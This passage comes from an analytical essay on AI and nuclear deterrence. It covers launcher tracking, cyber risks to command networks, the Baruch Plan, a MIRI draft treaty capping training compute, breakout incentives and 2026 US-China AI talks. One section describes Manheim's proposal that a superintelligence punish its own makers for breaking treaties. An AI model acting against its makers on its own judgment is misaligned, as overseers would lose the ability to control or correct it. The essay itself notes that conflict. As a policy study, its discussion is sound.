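Mobile launchers are a more promising target for AI. Satellites and other sensors already collect more data than human analysts can read, and software could learn to recognize launchers from the many photographs taken at Chinese military parades. If the software narrowed the area where each launcher might be, an attacker would need fewer nuclear warheads to bombard that area.

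A mobile missile launcher becomes harder to hit the longer it moves unseen. At 60 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its last known position after ten minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres if it can travel in any direction. After half an hour, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile, the area is nine times as large. Doubling the launcher's speed would quadruple the area. Roads and terrain reduce these figures, but the attacker still needs to see the launchers almost continuously.

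Ordinary cameras cannot do this, because they need daylight and fairly clear skies, and skies over land are that clear only about 30% of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that a satellite could have seen all four at once in only 64 of 8,760 hours.

Radar can see at night and through clouds, but continuous coverage is expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 radar satellites that would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and could have imaged a given place only 20–40% of the time. Coverage has since become cheaper, but its cost has fallen much less than the price of a single satellite. Companies have built radar satellites for $5–10 million each, but these are about a hundred times less capable of scanning large areas than the ones in the 2007 study. Matching one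 of the larger satellites, which had an estimated marginal cost of around $1 billion, would take about a hundred small ones, at a total cost of $0.5–1 billion.

In his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald simulated satellite networks and attacks on realistic missile forces. He found that tracking the launchers would require 50 or more radar satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures could defeat the system. Li had been less confident that the missiles would survive. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), he doubted that radar could follow China's missiles if its forces took fairly simple precautions, but he thought an arsenal as large as America's might still destroy them.

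Those precautions include netting, tunnels, radar jamming and decoys. Defenders can also disguise a real launcher as something ordinary. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would fit inside a vehicle outwardly identical to a common lorry. Hundreds of thousands of these lorries were on Soviet roads, and analysts could not have distinguished the launcher from them in even the sharpest satellite image.

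AI can strengthen such deceptions, for instance by generating many false radio signals. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* recounts RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" that helps deterrence survive. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase for a possible superweapon that could undermine deterrence. Both uses make sense, since deception can hide retaliatory forces from an attacker or an attack from its target. But deception favours the defender when the attacker has to locate every launcher.

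### Silos and command networks

Missile silos do not move, so an attacker already knows where to aim. Their owner can harden them, build more, or launch the missiles while enemy warheads are still in flight. Infrared satellites make this last option possible by detecting the heat of rocket engines. Launching early protects the missiles but increases the danger from false alarms. To destroy the missiles before they launch, an attacker would have to delay or confuse the warning.

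Cyberattack on command networks is the hardest route to judge. The American network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. An intrusion might disrupt several of them without the attacker having to find any submarines. Winter-Levy considered such an attack the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, perhaps by giving the attacker more time to strike the weapons physically.

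Governments can protect their nuclear command and communications systems by disconnecting them from outside networks, using several kinds of equipment, and distributing printed codes that hackers cannot alter. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon adds that damage to communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Even a completely successful attack on these systems might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, that was meant to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

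New technology can also make command more secure. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that thousands of small communications satellites could back up the few large ones that American forces now depend on. With 30,000 satellites in low orbit, about two dozen would be high in the sky from any point on Earth, and their owner could replace losses with frequent launches.

Current AI systems can already find software flaws and help exploit them. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Converging Risks* (2026), points out that this ability helps defenders as well as attackers. Finding a usable flaw now takes less expert labour, which weakens any system whose safety depends on attackers lacking skill or patience. But this does not show that anyone could disable a nuclear command network, because researchers mostly test AI on software that they can copy, run and attack repeatedly. Someone attacking a command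 network would face secret and partly non-digital equipment, need access to isolated systems, and have to make everything fail at a chosen hour.

Rehearsing an attack on the target's real nuclear network would also be risky, because the target might discover the intrusion and think that a first strike had begun. The attacker could practise on a model of the network instead, but the model would be only as accurate as the attacker's intelligence about the real one. Better AI could fill some gaps in that intelligence, but the attacker could not confirm that they were filled correctly without a live test.

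### Missile defence

A defence against a large attack would have to track hundreds of missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them all in less than 30 minutes. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. He thought it might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

AI could predict missile paths, design lighter interceptors and help distinguish warheads from decoys. But the software would need reliable data about the decoys, and the rival controls most of that data. The rival could hide its best decoys or alter their behaviour in missile tests it expected others to watch. Attackers also have decades of experience with decoys. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* records that American researchers were studying them by 1960.

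Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans, and Fearon links this to Russian worries about American missile defences. He suggests that a desperate state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Such measures could preserve deterrence, but they would make accidents and unauthorized use more likely.

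### What a sudden AI lead could change

Most of these conclusions assume that the defender has time to respond. Stefanick and Sanchez assessed known technologies and did not claim to forecast what a superintelligence might invent. Lalwani acknowledged that very rapid progress towards superintelligence could change her and Winter-Levy's assessment. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large AI lead could weaken the protection that mutual assured destruction has provided since the late 1950s. He notes that a successful counterforce strike could begin and end a great-power war within hours.

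Fearon replies that some obstacles do not depend on intelligence. AI cannot predict a private coin toss that decides where a submarine will go, and even a brilliant weapon design has to be manufactured and troops trained to use it. The attack would require thousands of uncertain steps to work together the first time. Geist makes the stronger claim that combining the necessary sensor data may be computationally intractable, even for a quantum computer. His argument is about finding forces amid decoys and missing information, so it would not rule out an attack that exploits a flaw in the command network.

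Fearon also argues that if people may credit AI with any power physics permits, they can always imagine a threat no policy could meet. This is a fair objection to treating such threats as forecasts, but it does not show that they are impossible, and AI has already greatly shortened some kinds of research.

How soon an attacker could disarm a rival depends on what it must build. New satellites, ocean sensors and interceptors would take time and be hard to hide, although AI-run factories might speed up production. A defender can quickly add netting and decoys and disperse its forces, but quieter submarines take longer to build. The attacker would gain most from software that exploited existing sensors and unknown flaws in command systems, because it could deploy the software before the rival noticed. Such software would pose a narrower threat than a general ability to disarm any rival.

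### Winning without touching the arsenal

A state might not need to disarm its rival. It could instead seek what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance, using cyberattacks, advanced drones or electromagnetic pulses that disable electronics. The obstacles to a disarming strike make a strategic monopoly less likely, because that requires stopping nuclear retaliation, but subnuclear dominance is still quite possible.

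Fearon argues that nuclear weapons change what superior strength can achieve. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can therefore prevail even if it is weaker. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Much faster economic growth in the United States would not remove that danger.

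Nuclear threats are most believable when a government's survival is at stake. They do less to protect distant allies, disputed islands or foreign markets. AI could help a state win conflicts over these interests. In Fearon's example, China uses better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A state could also make a series of gains, each too small to seem worth a nuclear war, until its rival had lost a great deal.

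The most destructive subnuclear weapons would be hard to use this way. If a cyberattack cut off a country's electricity, water and food distribution, so many people might die that its government would consider nuclear retaliation. To win safely, the attacker would have to keep the damage below a limit it could only guess. The attacker might avoid this problem by manipulating the rival's leaders or public instead. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the most urgent worries.

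*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that the winner of a race to AGI cannot simply impose its will on a nuclear rival if deterrence survives. If AGI destroys deterrence, the paper argues, the race endangers everyone, including the side that seems likely to win.

Secure retaliation also weakens the motive for preventive attack. In the earlier example, if the trailing state could use its surviving nuclear forces to insist on terms worth −20 instead of −60, it would need an 89% chance of success before attacking, up from 44%.

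### When belief is enough

That calculation helps only if the trailing state trusts its own deterrent. An attacker must be nearly sure that its plan will work, and Lalwani doubted that a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon. But the threatened country may act on a much weaker suspicion, since it could lose everything if the suspicion were correct.

Secrecy makes it hard to dispel the suspicion that a rival can track submarines. A state that can track them will hide this so that the rival does not change its methods, and a state that cannot track them cannot easily prove it. John Shanahan, a retired American general, warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode confidence in retaliation (Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Rumours of a breakthrough could have some of the same effect. Sarah Kreps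 argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI could be more dangerous than its arrival (Kreps, in Kreps and colleagues). She thinks faster and more open development might reduce the danger by giving rivals a clearer view of each other's abilities.

A government that fears a first strike has reason to send its launchers out of their bases and its submarines out of port. Fetter and Sankaran point out that satellites may detect these preparations even if they cannot track the forces afterwards. The other side would then see a brief chance to strike before the weapons disappeared, and might also mistake a defensive move for the start of an attack. Either side could have reason to act, even though neither could reliably disarm the other when the crisis began.

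The same government may also automate its warning and launch procedures to save time. Horowitz (2026), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, expects nuclear powers that are less confident in their second-strike capability to be more likely to adopt AI in ways that allow a conflict to escalate at machine speed. An error in such a system could start the war it was meant to deter, even if the rival never made the supposed breakthrough.

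## Treaties from the Baruch Plan to superintelligence

A treaty could remove the fear behind both preemptive and preventive attack if each side gave up a weapon on condition that its rival did too. Governments have seriously attempted this only once with a weapon that looked decisive. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to place them under international control. The negotiations had failed by the end of the year.

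### The plans of 1946

Some scientists wanted international control of nuclear weapons before anyone had tested one. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project and start negotiating, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. Neither leader took his advice. By March 1946 a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had written the US State Department a detailed plan for international control, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report after the two men who oversaw the work.

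The consultants did not think inspectors alone could stop a government from turning its civilian nuclear industry to military use. They proposed that a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could help make a bomb. Governments could still run power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it hard to use in weapons. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would hold all of them if the arrangement broke down. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

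President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and changed it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a very different plan.

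| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls dangerous work | An international authority owns the mines and dangerous plants | The authority runs dangerous plants, while private firms mine and refine | Governments, under a ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| Order of steps | The United States hands over bombs and plants in phases once the authority exists | A survey of Soviet resources comes first and American disarmament later | All atomic weapons destroyed within three months of the treaty taking force |
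| Punishment | Little specified | Swift punishment, possibly atomic attack, with no veto | Each country's own laws, with the Security Council veto kept |

In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952. The much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed five years later and carried out a series of "partial measures" to control the spread of nuclear weapons, according to *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026).

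### Why the negotiations failed

One explanation for the failure of the Baruch Plan is the terms Baruch set. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that Moscow's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to reveal both before the United States gave up anything, and Washington could then have walked away. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, because it required the United States to destroy its bombs before it could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building any.

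Historians who have studied Stalin doubt that better terms would have helped. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building a bomb, he did not seem to fear an arms race, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

Many American officials were also reluctant to accept international control of the bomb, which they thought they needed to offset the Soviet army in Europe. Some called it "the winning weapon". By mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost any hope it had for the talks and continued them for propaganda.

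Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to defeat the Baruch Plan. They blame muddled policymaking for many errors but doubt that clearer thinking would have saved the plan, because two problems would have troubled even sincere negotiators. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet secrets and left Moscow feeling less secure. Because only the United States had the bomb, any sequence of steps would also have left one side or the other vulnerable during the transition.

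The Baruch Plan's implications for AI depend on why it failed. If Stalin was the main obstacle, different leaders might reach an agreement, but a change of leaders would not be enough if the main obstacles were inspection and timing.

Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the two countries might have reached an agreement if they had been equally strong, since each could then have given up the same things. Consistent with this, the superpowers first agreed to limit their strategic arms in 1972, when their forces were roughly comparable. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study of the 1946 failure, appeared as the United States prepared for a second round of strategic arms talks.

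### What the case suggests about powerful technologies

The Baruch Plan shows that a government can adopt an idea that would normally seem utopian. The United States proposed to give up its monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world, and some hard-headed officials supported the offer. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that such support can be shallow. Baruch and his team wanted a deal only if it required no substantial American compromise, and they abandoned international control when they could not get such a deal.

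The planners also relied on a technology that did not work: denaturing, which was meant to make reactor fuel unusable in bombs. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, soon pointed out that it would not do so reliably. Proposals for AI that depend on tamper-proof chips or other untested monitoring devices run a similar risk.

Several differences make AI harder to control than the bomb was. Private companies build most of it, it is already in use throughout the economy, and a training run is less visible than a nuclear test. Additional nuclear weapons bring a state little extra security once it has a second-strike capability, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful, so the reward for cheating might never level off. But they think today's great powers know more about each other and have less directly opposed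 interests than the superpowers did in 1946. They stress that the Baruch Plan is only one case, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

### The monopoly and the preventive-war debate

The United States remained the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. By Fearon's and Powell's reasoning, this temporary advantage gave the United States a motive for preventive war.

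Some people argued that the United States should use its atomic monopoly. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy the atomic plants of any country it did not fully trust before they became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann also favoured preventive war. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued in 1946 that Britain and the United States should press Moscow to accept an international authority, even at the risk of war. He expected the Soviet Union to give way. He defended this position in a 1959 BBC interview and acknowledged that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

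The Truman administration did not attack, partly because its advantage was smaller than it looked. It had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and its reduced post-war army could not have stopped a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. In Powell's model, when war would destroy a third of what is at stake, a state should attack only if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 50 percentage points. NSC 68, a 1950 strategy paper written for Truman, rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find it morally repugnant. It also doubted that a surprise attack would make the Soviet Union surrender.

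Many officials also expected the American nuclear monopoly to last a long time. In 1944 the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that other countries could catch up within about four years, but Groves believed that the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and precision industry to do so. The 1949 Soviet test surprised most of them, so they did not know beforehand that their last chance to strike was passing.

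This restraint is only modest evidence that a country leading in AI would behave the same way, because the bomb did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. The United States could not reliably defeat the Soviet Union without unacceptable losses. A leader with a more powerful weapon, or a clearer view of its rival's progress, would be more tempted to strike. The case also offers little evidence about how the trailing side would behave, since the Soviet Union had no practical way to destroy American laboratories.

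### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Modern treaty proposals aim to stop dangerous AI before anyone builds it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium that borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a more detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, a Californian organization, thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably lead to human extinction.

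The draft limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform). Any training run above 10^24 operations would break the treaty, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

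Verification would start with the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections, and would track new ones from the few factories that make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to these sites until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices to do some of the monitoring.

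The treaty would also ban research that could make AI more capable or help people evade inspection. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could monitor them through interviews and intelligence work.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Members would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means. The drafters want almost every country to join, because otherwise the next-best developer would carry on. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

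Rough arithmetic shows why they include a ban on research. If an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the upper limit. But the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. After two more years of such progress, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 11 weeks. After a little over four years, the training run would take fewer than 10^22 operations, and the monitoring rules would no longer cover it.

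The draft also depends on early action because its limits apply mainly to training. Those limits would work less well if existing models could already do dangerous things or automate AI research. Governments would then also have to control how people used those models, which would require more intrusive monitoring. Rapid progress since November 2025 has made this problem more serious.

### The reward for breaking out

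In arms control, "breakout" means rushing to build a forbidden weapon before other countries can respond. A government that hid 1,600 H100s, worth about $50 million, could complete a training run at the upper limit in about a week. If it instead expelled the inspectors from a monitored site with 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run a thousand times larger than the limit in about four months, and its rivals would have only that long to stop it.

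Scher and colleagues recognize this weakness. If the treaty required countries to destroy existing chips and the factories that make them, breakout might take a decade or more. They chose not to go that far because people would lose the benefits of today's AI. They expect strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules to compensate for the shorter warning.

The temptation to break out of a treaty depends on whether leaders think they could control superintelligence. Those who think they could may see a chance of a decisive strategic advantage, while those who agree with MIRI that it would probably kill everyone have nothing to gain from building it first.

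Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that a state values lasting control at +10, loss of control at −100 and continued compliance by everyone at 0. Breaking out looks worthwhile if the state puts the chance of losing control below about 9%. If it also sees a 20% chance that its rival is cheating and will win, leaving it with terms worth −60, compliance has an expected value of −12 and the threshold for breaking out rises to 20%. This calculation leaves out punishment, but it shows how a government that suspects cheating could accept a risk it would otherwise reject.

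The treaty is meant to last until researchers can build superintelligence safely, but each apparent advance in safety research also makes breaking the treaty look less dangerous. Governments could be most tempted to break it shortly before the restrictions were due to end, especially if one government believed it had solved the safety problem and others did not.

### Punishment by the superintelligence itself

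*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes another way to deter cheating, a public agreement that anyone who breaks the rules on developing superintelligence should lose more than they gain. The superintelligence itself would carry out the punishment.

The trigger would be a breach of any widely endorsed treaty or norm on building superintelligence. Manheim expects a superintelligence with roughly human values to understand treachery, learn how its makers had broken their promises, and either deny them rewards or punish them. If people discussed the agreement widely enough beforehand, it would probably appear in the system's training data and be hard to hide. Manheim does not propose inspectors or a new enforcement body.

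He argues that cheating would then not benefit the cheater, because a system that shared human values would take away the cheater's gains, and one that did not would be disastrous for everyone, including the cheater.

This argument is weakest for a system that reliably obeys its makers and gives the treaty no weight. Manheim considers such a system untrustworthy and thinks building it would be self-defeating. A military government might disagree, since it would want a weapon to be obedient. It could also try to train the system to ignore the treaty.

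Deterrence also depends on the size of the punishment. If cheating brings a government a gain of 100 and punishment means a loss of 120, the government would still expect to gain from cheating unless it thought the chance of punishment was above 83%. If it put the chance at 25%, the loss would have to exceed 400 to deter it. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally" and would support other treaties. The agreement would also require developers to accept a system that might act against its own makers, which could conflict with efforts to keep AI under human control.

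### Joint international projects

Rival governments could also build advanced AI together. The authority proposed in the Acheson-Lilienthal report is an early model, since it would have conducted nuclear research as well as policing it. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

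Any advanced development outside such a project would break the agreement. Member governments would still need chip monitoring to detect it and sanctions or force to stop it. A stake in the project would give members less reason to race, as shares would in Bostrom's investment model. Each member could also learn what the others were doing from its own scientists inside the project.

A joint project would also create something valuable to steal. A country that seized a nuclear plant in 1946 would have gained only that plant, but one stolen copy of an AI model could contain most of what the project had achieved. Spreading data centres among members would stop any one host from seizing them all but give thieves more targets. A member with enough computers of its own could take a copy, leave and continue alone.

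Scher and colleagues reject a joint project as an immediate solution because an international team would not know how to make superintelligence safe either. They would consider one later, as part of the conditions for lifting their proposed ban. Waiting makes sense if accidents are the main danger. If war between rivals is the greater danger, an earlier project might be worth some technical risk, provided its members could trust each other not to take the results for themselves.

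### Inspecting AI without exposing secrets

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look closely to tell them apart. But AI is also deeply embedded in economies and armed forces, so a close look would reveal a great deal unrelated to the treaty. Nuclear technology is easier to inspect because it occupies a narrower part of the economy and needs distinctive facilities.

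AI is hard to inspect because it is widespread and its military and civilian versions look alike. Inspectors could examine it closely if it were confined to a few sites, or check it from a distance if its military version looked different. A government might refuse inspection simply to protect its secrets, and its rival could not distinguish this from cheating. Soviet resistance to inspection in 1946 created the same uncertainty.

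The MIRI draft avoids part of this problem by limiting the size of training runs whatever their purpose, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a model was military. But they would still need access to data centres that held commercial and government secrets, and Scher and colleagues accept that sensitive information could leak. Better monitoring devices might reduce this risk if they could confirm how much computation a site was using without revealing the data, but each government would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with them.

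Vaynman and Volpe propose a narrower arrangement, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, perhaps through special hardware, watermarks or safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as government contracts and access to large markets.

This could make it easier to negotiate limits on particular weapons. It would do less to reassure a state that feared a rival's general-purpose AI, because even a system labelled civilian might design weapons or find flaws in military networks.

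### Is enforcement by force a form of deterrence?

Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto punishment for violating the treaty. The journalist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace thought he was fighting over the wrong issue. If a great power broke the treaty, the other members could respond however they chose, including by war, even if it had a veto. If they were unwilling to risk war, abolishing the veto would not help.

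The MIRI draft has the same problem. If the United States or China broke the agreement, the other country could impose sanctions, restart its own AI programme or attack the violator's data centres, all of which it could do without a treaty. Using force to enforce the agreement against a great power is therefore a form of deterrence, and it is credible only if the threatened attack would work and the attacker could accept the consequences.

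A treaty can still make the threat more effective. It sets an agreed limit, so a government knows which actions will provoke a response. Inspections provide evidence, which makes an attack based on rumour less likely. Above all, a state that complies knows that its rival is under the same restrictions. A threat alone doesn't assure it of this, since the side making the threat might continue its own programme. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage could add inspections to their plans for similar reasons.

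If one state breaks the treaty, the victim can respond much more safely by restarting its own AI programme than by bombing a data centre, but this works only if it can catch up. In a slow race, a violator might gain a few months and then lose the benefits of the treaty. If AI could rapidly improve itself, those months might be decisive, and the victim would have to attack early or accept defeat. Faster AI progress would make a treaty depend more on force and leave less time to check whether an alarm was real.

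To enforce a treaty, the United States and China could put heavy pressure on a small state that tried to build superintelligence, although that state might resent rules made by the two leading powers. Enforcement would be harder against Russia, which has a large nuclear arsenal and could threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacked its data centres.

### Why great powers struggle to act together

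Even a well-designed treaty depends on governments seeing the danger in a similar way. In his 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, the political scientist Nathan Sears asked why states repeatedly fail to give threats to all of humanity the urgent attention they give to threats against themselves. He called this failure "macrosecuritization failure".

Sears argued that success depends on agreement among the great powers, and that rivalry makes this difficult. Leaders can describe the same technology as a danger to humanity, which favours common control, or as a danger to their own country if a rival gets it first, which favours a race. The second description usually prevails when relations are bad.

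The events of 1946 fit this account well. American leaders warned that atomic war could destroy civilization, but many also valued the bomb as a source of power over Moscow. Agreement is possible when governments see less to gain from a weapon. In 1972 the superpowers signed a convention banning biological weapons, which the United States had already renounced. But agreement about the danger did not remove the need for verification. The convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

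### US-China talks in late 2026

The United States and China now discuss AI regularly, but they have not agreed to limit its development. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they decided to start a new round of safety talks. Former American officials told the *South China Morning Post* that such talks could also give Washington useful information about Chinese advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Both sides could therefore have reason to attend even if neither wanted a treaty.

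When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments announced a formal dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

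Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work in practice.

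These steps could reduce the risk of a war that neither side wants. A working incident channel might let one government explain that a strange cyberattack came from a malfunctioning AI system, and human involvement could slow an automated escalation. But the steps would do little to reduce the motive for a preventive strike, because each country remains free to build the most powerful AI it can and neither has accepted inspections.

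Both governments have continued to compete during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organizations rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. At the summit, Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*). He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

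## A national Manhattan Project, or a company that leads

If agreements with China look too weak to rely on, the United States could try to build the strongest AI first and set the rules afterwards. Americans who favour this strategy often invoke the Manhattan Project. They expect a long lead to protect the country and leave time for safety work. Critics answer that a rival who expected the United States to gain such a lead would have good reason to attack before it was too late.

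However, private companies are building the strongest systems, and one of them could gain a decisive lead over its own government as well as foreign ones.

### The Commission's recommendation

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it on China. The first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed humans in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of that definition comes close to describing superintelligence.

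Companies would do much of the work. The Commission wanted the executive branch to have the money and authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre firms. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill orders for that equipment before others.

All 12 commissioners approved the report. The recommendation does not mention safety or how China might react to a declared race. The journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for the recommendation "threadbare".

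### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a much fuller case that June in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He presented it mainly as a prediction that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no government would leave superintelligence to a start-up.

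He thought the AI companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, without being nationalized outright, perhaps through a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

Aschenbrenner's most practical reason for a national project is the risk of theft. A spy who copied a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, would have the model. He thinks only a government can provide the vetting, surveillance and physical protection needed to stop a determined Chinese effort. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also describes the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly" penetrated by Chinese intelligence, but warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

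His other main reason is that no chief executive should control something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. He argues that courts, elections and military law have restrained armed power for centuries. He also doubts that competing companies could make the hardest safety decisions, such as whether to delay a training run after worrying test results when intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the previous model.

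In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a companion chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares the military stakes to the 1991 Gulf War. A coalition whose technology was roughly 20 to 30 years ahead defeated Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner has to assume that superintelligence could also disarm a nuclear power, which most specialists who have studied the problem doubt.

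### The Genesis Mission

President Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), also compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes "Genesis Mission" to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. But its purpose is to speed up science.

The order tells the Department of Energy to combine supercomputers, research data and other resources in an "American Science and Security Platform". Researchers are to train AI models on scientific data and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* lists the priority fields as advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. The Department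 of Energy (2025) set a goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

By October 2026 the Energy Department had selected 297 Genesis Mission projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). They came from more than 5,000 proposals, which Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, called its largest response ever (EconoTimes, *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*, 2026). The October awards included $159 million for larger "Phase II" projects (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026). The trillion-dollar computing cluster that Aschenbrenner imagines would cost about 6,000 times that $159 million.

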